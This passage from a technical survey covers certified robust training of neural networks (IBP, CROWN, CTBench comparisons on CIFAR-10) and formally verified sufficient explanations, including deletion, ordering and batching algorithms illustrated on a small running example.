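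De Palma calls all three losses expressive, a term from his earlier work with colleagues. An expressive loss rises continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss as its parameter goes from 0 to 1. The best parameter value depends strongly on the radius ε. De Palma's CC-IBP networks use α = 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255. Even a weight of 1% can matter, because the IBP loss can be very large when a network's intervals are wide.

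A low value of these losses does not prove that the network is robust. In the running example, the CC-IBP margin at α = 0.2 is 0.1, but IBP's lower bound is −1.5.

Other methods combine the same techniques differently. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and then runs an attack inside the resulting box for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate and the attack's underestimate can offset each other. For each unstable ReLU, IBP-R adds a penalty of u·|l|, twice the area of the ReLU's triangle relaxation. The formula in De Palma's appendix lacks the minus sign needed to make this product a penalty.

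### Why the loosest bounds often train best

Training with a tighter bound usually produces a worse network, even though the loss is closer to the true worst case. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The relaxations included DeepZ, which uses the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin; hBox, which tracks linear functions but replaces each unstable ReLU with an interval; and the pure version of CROWN-IBP, which never switches to IBP.

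| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified, digits, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

The tightness score summarizes how much each relaxation certifies, over a range of radii, on a digit classifier trained in the ordinary way. A higher score means a tighter relaxation. IBP has the lowest score, but training with it produced the best network in five of the six settings tested. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP was ahead by 0.7 points.

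Training with hBox produced worse networks than training with IBP, even though hBox is always at least as tight, so gradient descent must have failed to find the better weights. A relaxation that is always at least as tight as another certifies everything the other does, including on the other's best network. With a perfect optimizer, the tighter relaxation would therefore never do worse.

Jovanović and colleagues point to two obstacles, the first of which is discontinuity. For example, the function ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a weight w near 0, has a true minimum of 1, which IBP returns exactly. CROWN's area rule sets the slope of the ReLU's lower bound to 0 when w ≤ 0 and to 1 when w > 0, so CROWN's lower bound on the function drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past 0. The gradient just before the drop is 0, so it doesn't indicate that the drop is near.

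The second obstacle is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. CROWN's upper line has the slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights, and later layers multiply and add many such ratios. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear. For three affine layers of 100 units, CROWN's bounds can be ratios of polynomials with degrees up to 60,000. That figure is the worst case, but it suggests that there could be many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

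The table shows only that these properties are correlated with poor results. Jovanović and colleagues tested discontinuity more directly. They first loosened IBP by widening every interval by 1.5 on each side before each ReLU, and the trained digit classifier reached 77.3% certified accuracy. They then widened the intervals by varying amounts up to 1.5. This always gives tighter bounds, but they jump as the weights change. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 79.6%. With the most jumps, training failed completely and certified accuracy was 11.3%. Tighter bounds can therefore help, but enough discontinuity can cancel the benefit.

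If the optimization is at fault, a smoother loss should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) averages the loss over random changes to the weights to even out jumps and small dips. As its title indicates, this makes tight relaxations usable in training. Jovanović and colleagues instead redesigned the relaxations, but fixing one property often harmed another, and none of their variants beat IBP.

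Another explanation is the kind of network that IBP produces. In the example with the weight w, the IBP limit falls twice as fast as CROWN's when w grows, so IBP training pushes harder towards weights whose effects do not cancel. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that only IBP-based training tightens IBP's bounds in the way that Mao, Müller and colleagues found.

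This account is compatible with the first and may explain part of the gap between IBP and CROWN. The argument about a perfect optimizer does not apply to these two methods, because CROWN can be looser than IBP on IBP-trained networks.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In CTBench, a library and benchmark published in 2025, Mao, Balauca and Vechev reimplemented the main methods in one code base and tuned each by grid search. They often obtained higher certified accuracy than the original papers reported. However, they compared only one configuration per method, and often chose one with higher certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy.

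Kaulen and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves instead. For each method and radius, they ran an automated search over the important training settings, with three runs of 100 trials. They kept every configuration that no other beat on both clean and certified accuracy. To save time, they estimated certified accuracy during the search with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, and ran α,β-CROWN only on the selected networks, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

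The table compares CTBench's results with the configurations, marked "retuned", that Kaulen and colleagues matched to them. The last three rows come from separate experiments by De Palma and by Melis and colleagues. All the networks use the same basic seven-layer design, but the verifiers and time limits vary.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
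| IBP, CTBench | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP, CTBench | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15% | 64.44% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
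| CC-IBP | 79.83% | 63.51% | 54.13% | 34.89% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At the smaller radius, plain IBP is still about ten points behind the newer losses SABR and MTL-IBP in clean accuracy and more than eight points behind in certified accuracy, even after retuning. CROWN-IBP gained the most from retuning, which suggests that earlier comparisons had understated its performance.

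At 8/255, most certified accuracies are within about a point of each other. All four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared contribute to the best combined trade-off curve, and plain IBP is among the best when clean accuracy has priority. They conclude that progress at this radius has stalled since the first IBP-based methods. The standard deviation across repeated training runs was as high as 0.5 points, so many of the differences in the table could be noise.

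Researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set, so published figures overstate how well these networks would do on new images. Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on the test set in their main comparison, to match earlier work. When they instead tuned on a held-out fifth of the training images, every method did worse at 2/255, though part of the drop may come from training on fewer images.

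### Learning from a network that cannot be certified

The CC-Dist rows come from De Palma's use of distillation, in which a student network learns partly from the outputs or internal values of a teacher network. The teacher here is adversarially trained, so it is accurate and hard to attack but almost impossible to certify. The student trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differing from the teacher in the last hidden layer.

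Like CC-IBP, the penalty mixes the student's value for each unit at the attacked input with its IBP limits, using the same α. This gives an interval, and the penalty is the largest squared distance from any point in it to the teacher's value at the clean input.

At 2/255, distillation from a teacher with almost no certified accuracy raised the student's clean accuracy by 1.8 points and its certified accuracy by 0.9 points, averaged over six runs. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by about one point, with no clear change in certified accuracy.

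AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, transfers predicted class probabilities instead of hidden values. Its loss has the form of MTL-IBP, but the attack term penalizes the difference between the student's probabilities at the attacked input and the teacher's at the clean input. In a comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of the test images and CC-Dist 59.80%, but both used settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-Dist reached about 64.4% in De Palma's own experiments, so most of the gap probably reflects tuning and the choice of teacher.

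### What certification costs in ordinary accuracy

De Palma's teacher and student networks have the same architecture, so comparing them shows roughly how much additional accuracy a network loses when trained for certification, beyond what it loses to adversarial training. The certified figures cover the first 500 test images.

| Network | ε | Clean | Withstands AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
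| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Student | 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

Clean accuracy drops by 6.7 points at the smaller radius and 23 points at the larger one. At 8/255, the verifier proved nearly as many images robust as withstood AutoAttack, so a better verifier could add little for this student. Further progress at that radius requires a more robust network.

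This drawback may not be inherent in IBP. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This is consistent with the result that no ReLU network that computes |x| has exact IBP bounds on every box, because an approximation may have small errors. But the proof doesn't show how to find such a network by training, or that it would have a practical size.

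Certified accuracy also depends on the network's architecture. SortNet, whose layers limit how fast the output can change, reached 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy at radius 8/255. Its certified accuracy was over four percentage points higher than that of any ReLU network in the earlier table. At 2/255, its certified accuracy was 56.94%, well below that of the best ReLU networks. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

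The type of perturbation also affects how difficult this training is. Rotating or scaling an image involves only a few parameters, so training can split their range into small intervals and apply IBP to one chosen at random for each batch. Singh and colleagues report that CGT, a method of this kind, achieved both high accuracy and high certified robustness on a self-driving data set.

### What goes wrong in training

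The most obvious failure is a network that gives every input the same label. Such a network is perfectly robust, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy, and both equal the share of test inputs with that label. The 11.3% in the experiment with discontinuous bounds fits this failure, since about 11.3% of the test digits are ones. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, both accuracies would be 10%. If all ten scores are equal for every input, the loss stays at log 10, or about 2.3. A slower ramp-up or a higher weight on the clean loss may prevent this failure.

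Giving the bounds too little weight causes a less visible failure. Melis and colleagues gradually lowered the weight of the IBP loss on TinyImageNet, a data set with 200 classes. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack kept rising, but certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply, as the network became too hard to verify. Tracking only the first two would miss this, so it helps to run a fast verifier on a sample of images during training.

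For one MTL-IBP network at ε = 2/255, CROWN alone, which takes little compute, proved about 51% of the test images robust, while branch and bound proved 63%. Using CROWN alone to choose training settings could therefore favor ones that give the bounds too much weight.

Stronger verification takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks at this radius with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the trade-off curve unchanged. The number of training trials was harder to reduce because better settings kept turning up throughout the search.

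### Networks with bounds built into the design

Instead of training an ordinary network until its bounds become tight, one can choose an architecture that makes them easy to compute. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network f as the difference of two subnetworks, P and N:

f(x) = P(x) − N(x)

Both subnetworks have only non-negative weights and increasing activations, so their outputs never fall when an input rises. If a and b are the lowest and highest corners of the box, then

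P(a) − N(b) ≤ f(x) ≤ P(b) − N(a)

for every x in the box. Evaluating both subnetworks at the two corners is enough to compute these limits, whatever the depth.

The limits depend on how the function is split. For example, 1 − |x − 1| has the true range [0, 1] for x between 0 and 2. One split uses P = x and N = 2·max(x − 1, 0), which gives [−2, 2]. Another uses P = min(x, 1) and N = max(x − 1, 0), which gives [−1, 1]. Gradient descent minimizes the prediction error plus β times the width of the interval, so it favors splits that give narrow intervals.

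No split can make the interval narrower than the function's total variation, which is the largest total of the rises and falls in its output along any path where no input decreases. In this example, the function rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the second split is the best possible.

The same result shows that no split could prove the query in the running example with x1 and x2 free. Along the path (−1, −1), (0, −1), (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), the margin is 2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. It changes by 4 in total, so the interval must be at least 4 wide. For any split, the interval's two ends add up to the sum of the margins at the two corners, 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. The lower limit is therefore at most (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5, which is also CROWN's lower limit. Training would have to change the function as well as the split to make the query provable.

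Fingerhut and colleagues compared their two-corner calculation with CROWN and α-CROWN on the same eight-layer mixed-monotone networks, using a small regression problem with one input. Their intervals were on average 5% wider than the range found by sampling, compared with 26% for CROWN and 0.2% for α-CROWN. The two-corner calculation took 0.21 milliseconds, CROWN took 54 and α-CROWN took 4,330. With four layers, CROWN's intervals were slightly narrower than those from the two-corner calculation.

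IBP gives exactly the same limits on these networks, because non-negative weights rule out the opposing effects within a subnetwork that IBP does not account for. The two-corner calculation was still about 11 times faster than the IBP implementation tested. Training on the interval's width had a larger effect. On a model of connected water tanks, a weight of β = 0.01 reduced the interval from 1.88 times the sampled range to almost exactly that range. The share of variance the network explained fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, but it fell to 86% at β = 1.

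Fingerhut and colleagues tested the design only on small regression problems, so it is unclear whether it would reduce the loss of accuracy in certified image classifiers.

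## Finding a sufficient explanation one feature at a time

If we can prove that a prediction is robust when only some features vary, the fixed features are enough to guarantee the predicted class and can serve as an explanation. Finding a small set of fixed features is difficult, and testing each candidate set takes one robustness query.

### What makes an explanation sufficient

Suppose a network predicts class c at an example x, and let S be a set of features. S is a sufficient explanation if

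margin(x′) > 0 for every input x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all features i in S.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applied this idea to neural networks. Abduction means inferring a hypothesis that would entail an observation. Here the observation is the predicted class, and the hypothesis is that the features in S keep their values from x. The remaining features may take any value in their domains.

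Allowing the free features to take any value is often too demanding. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that classify the sentiment of a text from one vector per word. If the free words' vectors can take any value, a few fixed words can rarely guarantee the class, so the explanation is usually the whole text. The paper therefore confines each free word to a region around its own vector. For images, each free feature is usually allowed to vary by at most ε.

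Testing whether S is sufficient is then a robustness query in which the features outside S are free. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) used this link to compute explanations with an existing verifier, Marabou. They explained decisions of the 300-unit aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex had verified. Earlier exact methods had handled networks with a few tens of ReLU units.

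For the running example at ε = 1, the possible queries give these results:

| Free features | Fixed features (S) | True minimum margin | CROWN's lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 | x1, x3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x3 | x1, x2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x1, x2 | x3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x1, x3 | x2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x2, x3 | x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1, x2, x3 | none | −0.5 | −1.5 |

{x1} and {x3} are each sufficient, but {x2} is not. Adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because the box can only shrink. The set of all features is therefore a sufficient but useless explanation of any prediction.

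### Minimal and minimum explanations

A sufficient explanation is minimal if removing any single feature makes it insufficient. Removing several features then also makes it insufficient, because adding features to a sufficient explanation keeps it sufficient. A minimum explanation is a sufficient explanation with the fewest possible features.

In the running example, {x1} and {x3} are each both minimal and minimum. A minimal explanation is not always minimum, however. For example, if x1 alone guarantees a prediction, and x2 and x3 guarantee it together but not individually, then {x2, x3} is minimal because it needs both features, but only {x1} is minimum.

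Counterexamples help find a minimum explanation. Every sufficient explanation must contain at least one of the features that a counterexample changes, because otherwise it would still allow the counterexample. The input (1, 0, 1) changes x1 and x3, so every explanation in the running example must contain x1 or x3. Ignatiev and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly picks a smallest set that includes a feature from every counterexample found so far, and tests whether it is sufficient. Here it would test the empty set, find the counterexample (1, 0, 1), then test {x1} and stop because that set is sufficient, using two queries in total.

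Finding a minimum explanation takes exponentially many queries in the worst case, while a minimal explanation needs only one query per feature. Ignatiev and colleagues compared the two on 12 tabular data sets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. With a mixed-integer solver and half an hour per data set, they found minimal explanations for every example in all 12 data sets and minimum explanations for every example in nine. On those nine, minimal explanations contained 58% of the features on average and minimum ones 53%. For networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, a minimal explanation took about 53 seconds, and they found no minimum explanation within an hour. Since minimum explanations are only slightly smaller, most later work looks for minimal ones.

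### The deletion algorithm

The standard method starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them in turn:

1. Put all the features in S and choose a traversal order.
2. Take the next feature. Ask the verifier whether the prediction holds when this feature and all those already freed vary by at most ε.
3. If the verifier returns a proof, remove the feature from S. If it returns a counterexample or "unknown", or runs out of time, keep the feature in S.
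4. Return S once every feature has had its turn.

If the verifier is sound, the final set S is always sufficient. S starts with every feature fixed, so it is trivially sufficient, and it shrinks only when the verifier proves that the smaller set is also sufficient. A failed query leaves S unchanged, so Huang and Marques-Silva can treat a timeout as a counterexample without losing the guarantee.

The final set is guaranteed to be minimal only if the verifier is complete and finishes every query. Suppose the algorithm kept feature j because the verifier found a counterexample when j was freed. Later steps can only free more features, so that counterexample still lies in the box created by freeing j from the final set. Feature j therefore can't be dropped. If the verifier returned "unknown" instead, the algorithm kept j without a counterexample, and j may be unnecessary.

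Taking the features in the order x1, x2, x3, a complete verifier proves that x1 can vary without changing the prediction, then that x1 and x2 can vary together. When all three are free, it finds the counterexample (1, 0, 1), so x3 stays fixed and the explanation returned is {x3}.

With CROWN, the algorithm also frees x1, because the lower limit is 0.5. With x1 and x2 free, the limit is −0.5, so the algorithm keeps x2. It then frees x3 together with x1, gets −0.5 again and keeps x3. The result, {x2, x3}, is a valid explanation but larger than necessary.

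Of the two features in this set, x3 stays because freeing it would allow a real counterexample, while x2 stays only because CROWN's bound was too loose. The output doesn't distinguish between them, although some newer methods mark features like x2 as undecided.

The explanation also depends on the order in which the features are tested. In the order x3, x2, x1, a complete verifier returns {x1} instead of {x3}. CROWN also returns {x1}, because its only failed query is the last one, where the property is actually false. A good order can therefore make up for some of the looseness in the bounds. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) points out that explanations of decisions about individual people depend on order in the same way.

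### How much larger loose bounds make the explanations

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) made an early measurement of this effect in *VERIX*. Their system, VeriX, runs the deletion algorithm on images, with one feature per pixel. They compared Marabou's complete search, limited to 300 seconds per query, with DeepPoly, which only propagates bounds. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST at ε = 5% of the pixel range and traffic signs from GTSRB at ε = 0.5%. VeriX checked the pixels either in random order or in order of sensitivity, which starts with the pixels whose change affects the predicted class's score least.

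| Images and order | Pixels, complete | Pixels, DeepPoly | Time, complete | Time, DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, by sensitivity | 180.6 | 330.8 | 175 s | 106 s |
| Digits, random | 294.2 | 467.4 | 157 s | 100 s |
| Traffic signs, by sensitivity | 357.0 | 385.2 | 854 s | 858 s |
| Traffic signs, random | 383.5 | 400.2 | 814 s | 816 s |

With the sensitivity order, DeepPoly's explanations were 83% larger for digits but only 8% larger for traffic signs. For digits, the loose bounds mattered more than the order, since DeepPoly kept more pixels even with the sensitivity order than complete search did with a random order.

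Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between the data sets to ε. At the smaller radius, bound propagation alone can often answer the query, so complete search adds little. This would also explain why DeepPoly saved no time on the traffic signs. The networks may also have contributed. Both have only 20 ReLU units, but the digit network has them in two layers and the traffic-sign network in one, so loose intermediate bounds can build up only in the digit network. Separating the two causes would require an experiment that varied only ε.

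Bound propagation can handle much larger networks than complete search. On convolutional networks with about 51,000 and 106,000 ReLU units, a DeepPoly query at ε = 3% took 2.3 seconds for digits and 8.5 seconds for traffic signs. The algorithm needs one query per pixel, so an explanation took about 31 minutes for a digit and 2.4 hours for a traffic sign. Complete search took longer, 83 minutes and 3.6 hours, on convolutional networks with only 20 ReLU units, though on a different machine.

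### Comparison with Anchors and LIME

Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with two popular heuristic methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input. Anchors looks for part of the input that keeps the prediction the same with high probability. For images, it divides the picture into segments and selects some of them.

| Method | Pixels, digits | Pixels, traffic signs | Time, digits | Time, traffic signs |
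|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, complete, by sensitivity | 180.6 | 357.0 | 175 s | 854 s |
| LIME | 432.8 | 452.9 | 9 s | 8 s |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 557.7 | 13 s | 26 s |

To test the Anchors explanations, the team overlaid the selected segments on other images from the same data set. After 10 overlays per image, the prediction had never changed for 85% of the digit explanations and 72% of the traffic-sign explanations. After 1,000 overlays, this was true of only 37% and 15%. In one case, the network classified a "keep right" sign on a new background as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence.

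This shows that Anchors explanations are often not sufficient for large changes, but it doesn't show that VeriX's are. Wu and colleagues list VeriX as 100% robust because of its proofs, which cover changes of at most 5% or 0.5% per pixel. Replacing the background with another image changes many pixels by far more than that. The small radius also helps keep VeriX's explanations small, so their sizes are not directly comparable with those of Anchors explanations either.

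The two approaches can be combined. La Malfa and colleagues take the words that Anchors selects and add the fewest extra words that make the set sufficient within the chosen region. The result keeps most of the original explanation and is guaranteed to be sufficient in that region, which Anchors alone can't ensure.

### What a feature's presence or absence means

x1 can still affect the margin even though the explanation {x3} leaves it out. With x3 fixed, changing x1 alone can lower the margin from 2.5 to 0.5, and {x1} is also a minimal explanation. VeriX's term for the freed features, "irrelevant", is easy to misread as meaning that they have no influence.

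With an incomplete verifier, a feature's presence in an explanation can also mislead. CROWN's explanation {x2, x3} contains x2, which belongs to no minimal explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that an explanation that includes skin tone could reveal bias in a diagnosis model, but an explanation could also include a protected characteristic like this only because a bound was loose.

La Malfa and colleagues test for bias more directly by freeing only the protected features. A counterexample shows that these features can change the decision by themselves, so every sufficient explanation must include at least one of them. A proof that the decision stays the same rules this out. In the running example, CROWN's lower limit with only x2 free is 1.5, so x2 passes this test even though the deletion algorithm kept it in the explanation. The test misses cases where a protected feature matters only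 in combination with others.

### How the explanation depends on ε

A sufficient explanation holds for one radius, and a different radius can give a completely different answer. In the running example, the minimal explanations are:

| ε | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| Below 0.83 | the empty set |
| From 0.83 to just below 1.25 | {x1} and {x3} |
| From 1.25 to just below 2.5 | {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} |
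| 2.5 or more | {x1, x2, x3} |

At ε = 1, {x3} is enough, but at ε = 1.5 every explanation must contain x1. Huang and Marques-Silva state that the number of minimal explanations never falls as ε grows. In this example the number drops from two to one at ε = 2.5, which contradicts their claim.

Real classifiers show the same extremes. For one handwritten zero, VeriX could free every pixel at ε = 1% but relatively few at ε = 100%. La Malfa and colleagues report a ten-word film review whose smallest explanation was already the whole review at ε = 0.1.

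Wu and colleagues accept that choosing ε is difficult, so they compute explanations at several radii and colour each pixel by the radius at which it becomes free. The user can then see how the explanation changes and pick a radius that suits the application. However, each additional radius requires another run of the algorithm.

If the input is fully robust at the chosen radius ε, the deletion algorithm frees every feature and returns an empty explanation. This is the best possible result as a guarantee, but it doesn't help a user who asks why the network chose class A. Wu and colleagues treat it as a sign that ε is too small to give a meaningful explanation. Raising ε doesn't always help, because a network that gives every input the same label has an empty explanation at any radius.

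### Unnatural inputs in the box

A larger box also contains more inputs that would never occur in practice. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. Fixing some set of pixels might guarantee that the classifier returns 0 for every real image of a digit, yet the set would not meet the formal definition of an explanation if the classifier returns 1 when the other pixels show part of a cat. The explanation then has to include extra pixels just to exclude such images.

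One reply is to choose the region more carefully. Wu and colleagues say that a suitable ε keeps the counterexamples close to realistic data, and La Malfa and colleagues use the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word's nearest neighbours. If the user is worried about an attacker, the box should still include unnatural inputs, because an attacker can use them.

A more thorough fix is to add a detector that recognizes realistic inputs and require the prediction to hold only for inputs the detector accepts. Finding a minimal explanation for a decision tree takes polynomial time, but Amir and colleagues show that adding a neural network detector can make the problem NP-hard, because explaining the combination is at least as hard as explaining the detector. The guarantee also depends on the detector being right, and recognizing unrealistic inputs is often harder than the original classification.

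Even a perfect detector creates a new problem, because a sufficient explanation can then name a feature that the classifier does not use. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) consider a classifier that uses only feature f1 and returns 1 when f1 = 0. If f2 = 0 only occurs with f1 = 0 in the real world, then f2 = 0 is also a sufficient explanation for the output 1.

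There can be very many such superfluous explanations. In another of their examples, the classifier returns the value of one feature, which is 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. With 20 other features, all equal to 1, any ten of them form a minimal explanation, which gives 184,756 explanations besides the returned feature itself. Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping only the explanations that apply to the widest set of realistic inputs. In the first example, f1 = 0 covers every realistic input that f2 = 0 covers, and more, so only f1 = 0 remains. Finding these explanations is even harder, and the faster version, which checks only a sample of inputs, gives weaker guarantees.

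### Whether smaller explanations are more useful

Most work in this area treats smaller explanations as better. *FAME* describes the most concise explanations as the most useful, and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) calls size a crucial factor in how helpful an explanation is. User studies offer some evidence for this. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 participants in which larger explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

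However, satisfaction is a weak test of usefulness. The same survey cites a study in which rule-based and example-based explanations persuaded people to rely more on an AI system, even when it was wrong, without significantly improving their performance on the task. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, makes the more modest claim that size is an indicator of complexity.

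As the earlier comparisons show, an explanation's size also depends on factors unrelated to the user. For the same prediction, a weaker verifier can make the explanation larger, and a smaller ε can make it smaller. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues consider the number of fixed features only a rough measure of how general an explanation is (*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*). An explanation can instead give each feature an interval. In the running example, with x1 and x2 free, any x3 from −1 up to just below 0.5 guarantees class A. This interval covers far more inputs than x3 = 0, although both explanations constrain only x3.

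A user who mainly wants a small explanation can also relax the guarantee. A probabilistic explanation requires the prediction to hold for most values of the free features instead of all of them, so it doesn't rule out counterexamples, but it can be arbitrarily smaller than any minimum explanation.

Ignatiev and colleagues found that even a minimal explanation can be hard to make sense of. Their algorithm tried the pixels of digit images from the top left to the bottom right, so it freed most of the top and kept the bottom. They concede that the result, though logically correct, gives some users no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. They add that a prediction has many minimal explanations, so users can look for one that makes more sense to them. When the algorithm tried the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark pixels before the light ones, it returned different explanations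 with the same guarantee.

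## Using bounds to order features and free many at once

In the running example, CROWN found the minimal explanation {x1} with the features tested in the order x3, x2, x1, but only the larger {x2, x3} in the order x1, x2, x3. A good order starts with the features that matter least. We don't know which those are before computing the explanation, but bounds let us estimate them with little computation. Bounds can also prove that a group of features can all vary at once, without testing them one by one.

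### Ordering features by their bounds

VeriX estimates how much each pixel matters by blacking it out or inverting its brightness and recording how the network's confidence changes. Both edits can change a pixel by far more than ε. If pixels may vary by only 1%, the effect of turning a black pixel white is a poor guide to whether the algorithm can free that pixel.

Its successor, VeriX+, takes ε into account. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, compute the order as follows:

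1. Let one feature vary by ε and fix all the others.
2. Use IBP or CROWN to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score.
3. Do this for every feature, in parallel, and sort the features from the highest bound to the lowest.

A high bound means the feature cannot lower the score much by itself, so VeriX+ tries to free it early. The complete verifier Marabou then answers the robustness queries.

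In the running example, class B always scores 0, so a bound on A's score is also a bound on the margin. At ε = 1 the bounds are:

| Free feature | CROWN's lower limit | IBP's lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

CROWN puts x1 last in the order. If CROWN also answers the queries, x2 and x3 can be freed in either order, and verification fails only when x1 is freed too. The explanation is therefore {x1}, which is minimal.

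IBP gives x1 and x2 the same bound, because it allows h1 and h2 to be 1 together even when only x2 varies, and it puts x3 first. If IBP also answers the queries, it frees x3, but freeing x1 or x2 as well gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the explanation is {x1, x2}. The loose answers cause this, not the order, since CROWN or a complete verifier returns {x1} with the same order, however the tie between x1 and x2 is broken.

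With more than two classes, ordering features by their effect on the predicted class's score can be misleading, because a feature that lowers every score equally doesn't change the prediction. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, therefore order the features by a lower bound on the margin. They also compared several orders using the same verifier. On a traffic-sign network with two hidden layers of 50 units, explanations averaged 852 pixels with VeriX's order, which doesn't use bounds, 290 with VeriX+'s, which does, and 287 with margin bounds from either IBP or α-CROWN.

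However, tighter bounds do not guarantee a better order. On a digit network of the same design, α-CROWN's order gave an explanation size of 102 pixels, larger than VeriX's 94, IBP's 83 and VeriX+'s 77. This may be because a bound on each feature alone, however tight, does not capture how the features combine.

### Testing features in batches

A good order does not by itself reduce the number of queries, and a digit image of 28 × 28 pixels still needs 784. VeriX+ saves queries with a binary search over the ordered list:

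1. Split the list into two halves, and test whether the first half can vary along with everything already freed.
2. If it can, free the whole half. If it cannot, split it and repeat, until a single feature fails and stays in the explanation.
3. Do the same with the second half.

With a complete verifier, freeing features in batches gives the same result as testing them one at a time, because a batch passes only if each of its features would have passed in turn. In the running example, with the order x2, x3, x1, one query frees x2 and x3 together and another shows that x1 must stay fixed, so batching takes two queries instead of three.

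Binary search saves more when it can free more features. For a digit image, the recurrence that Wu and colleagues derive gives two queries if every pixel can vary, but 1,295 if every pixel has to stay fixed. In De Palma and colleagues' experiments, binary search cut the time from 183 to 65 seconds on a digit network with 20 ReLU units, where explanations averaged 71 pixels. On another digit network with about 230,000 units, where explanations had over 450 pixels, it took 9,165 seconds, compared with 7,980 for testing the pixels one by one.

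VeriX+ can also use a variant of QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004. When the first half fails, QuickXplain tests the second half before splitting anything, so it can free later features ahead of earlier ones. This can repair a bad order. With the order x1, x2, x3 and CROWN as the verifier, it proceeds as follows:

| Features allowed to vary | CROWN's lower limit | Result |
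|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | −0.5 | try the other half |
| x3 | 1.5 | free x3 |
| x1, x3 | −0.5 | try x2 instead |
| x2, x3 | 0.5 | free x2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | −1.5 | keep x1 |

The explanation is {x1}, whereas testing one feature at a time in this order gave {x2, x3}. Finding the smaller explanation took five queries instead of three. When every feature has to stay in the explanation, m features take 2(m − 1) queries, which would be four here. Wu and colleagues give this as the worst case, but a case like this one, where some features stay and others are freed, can take more.

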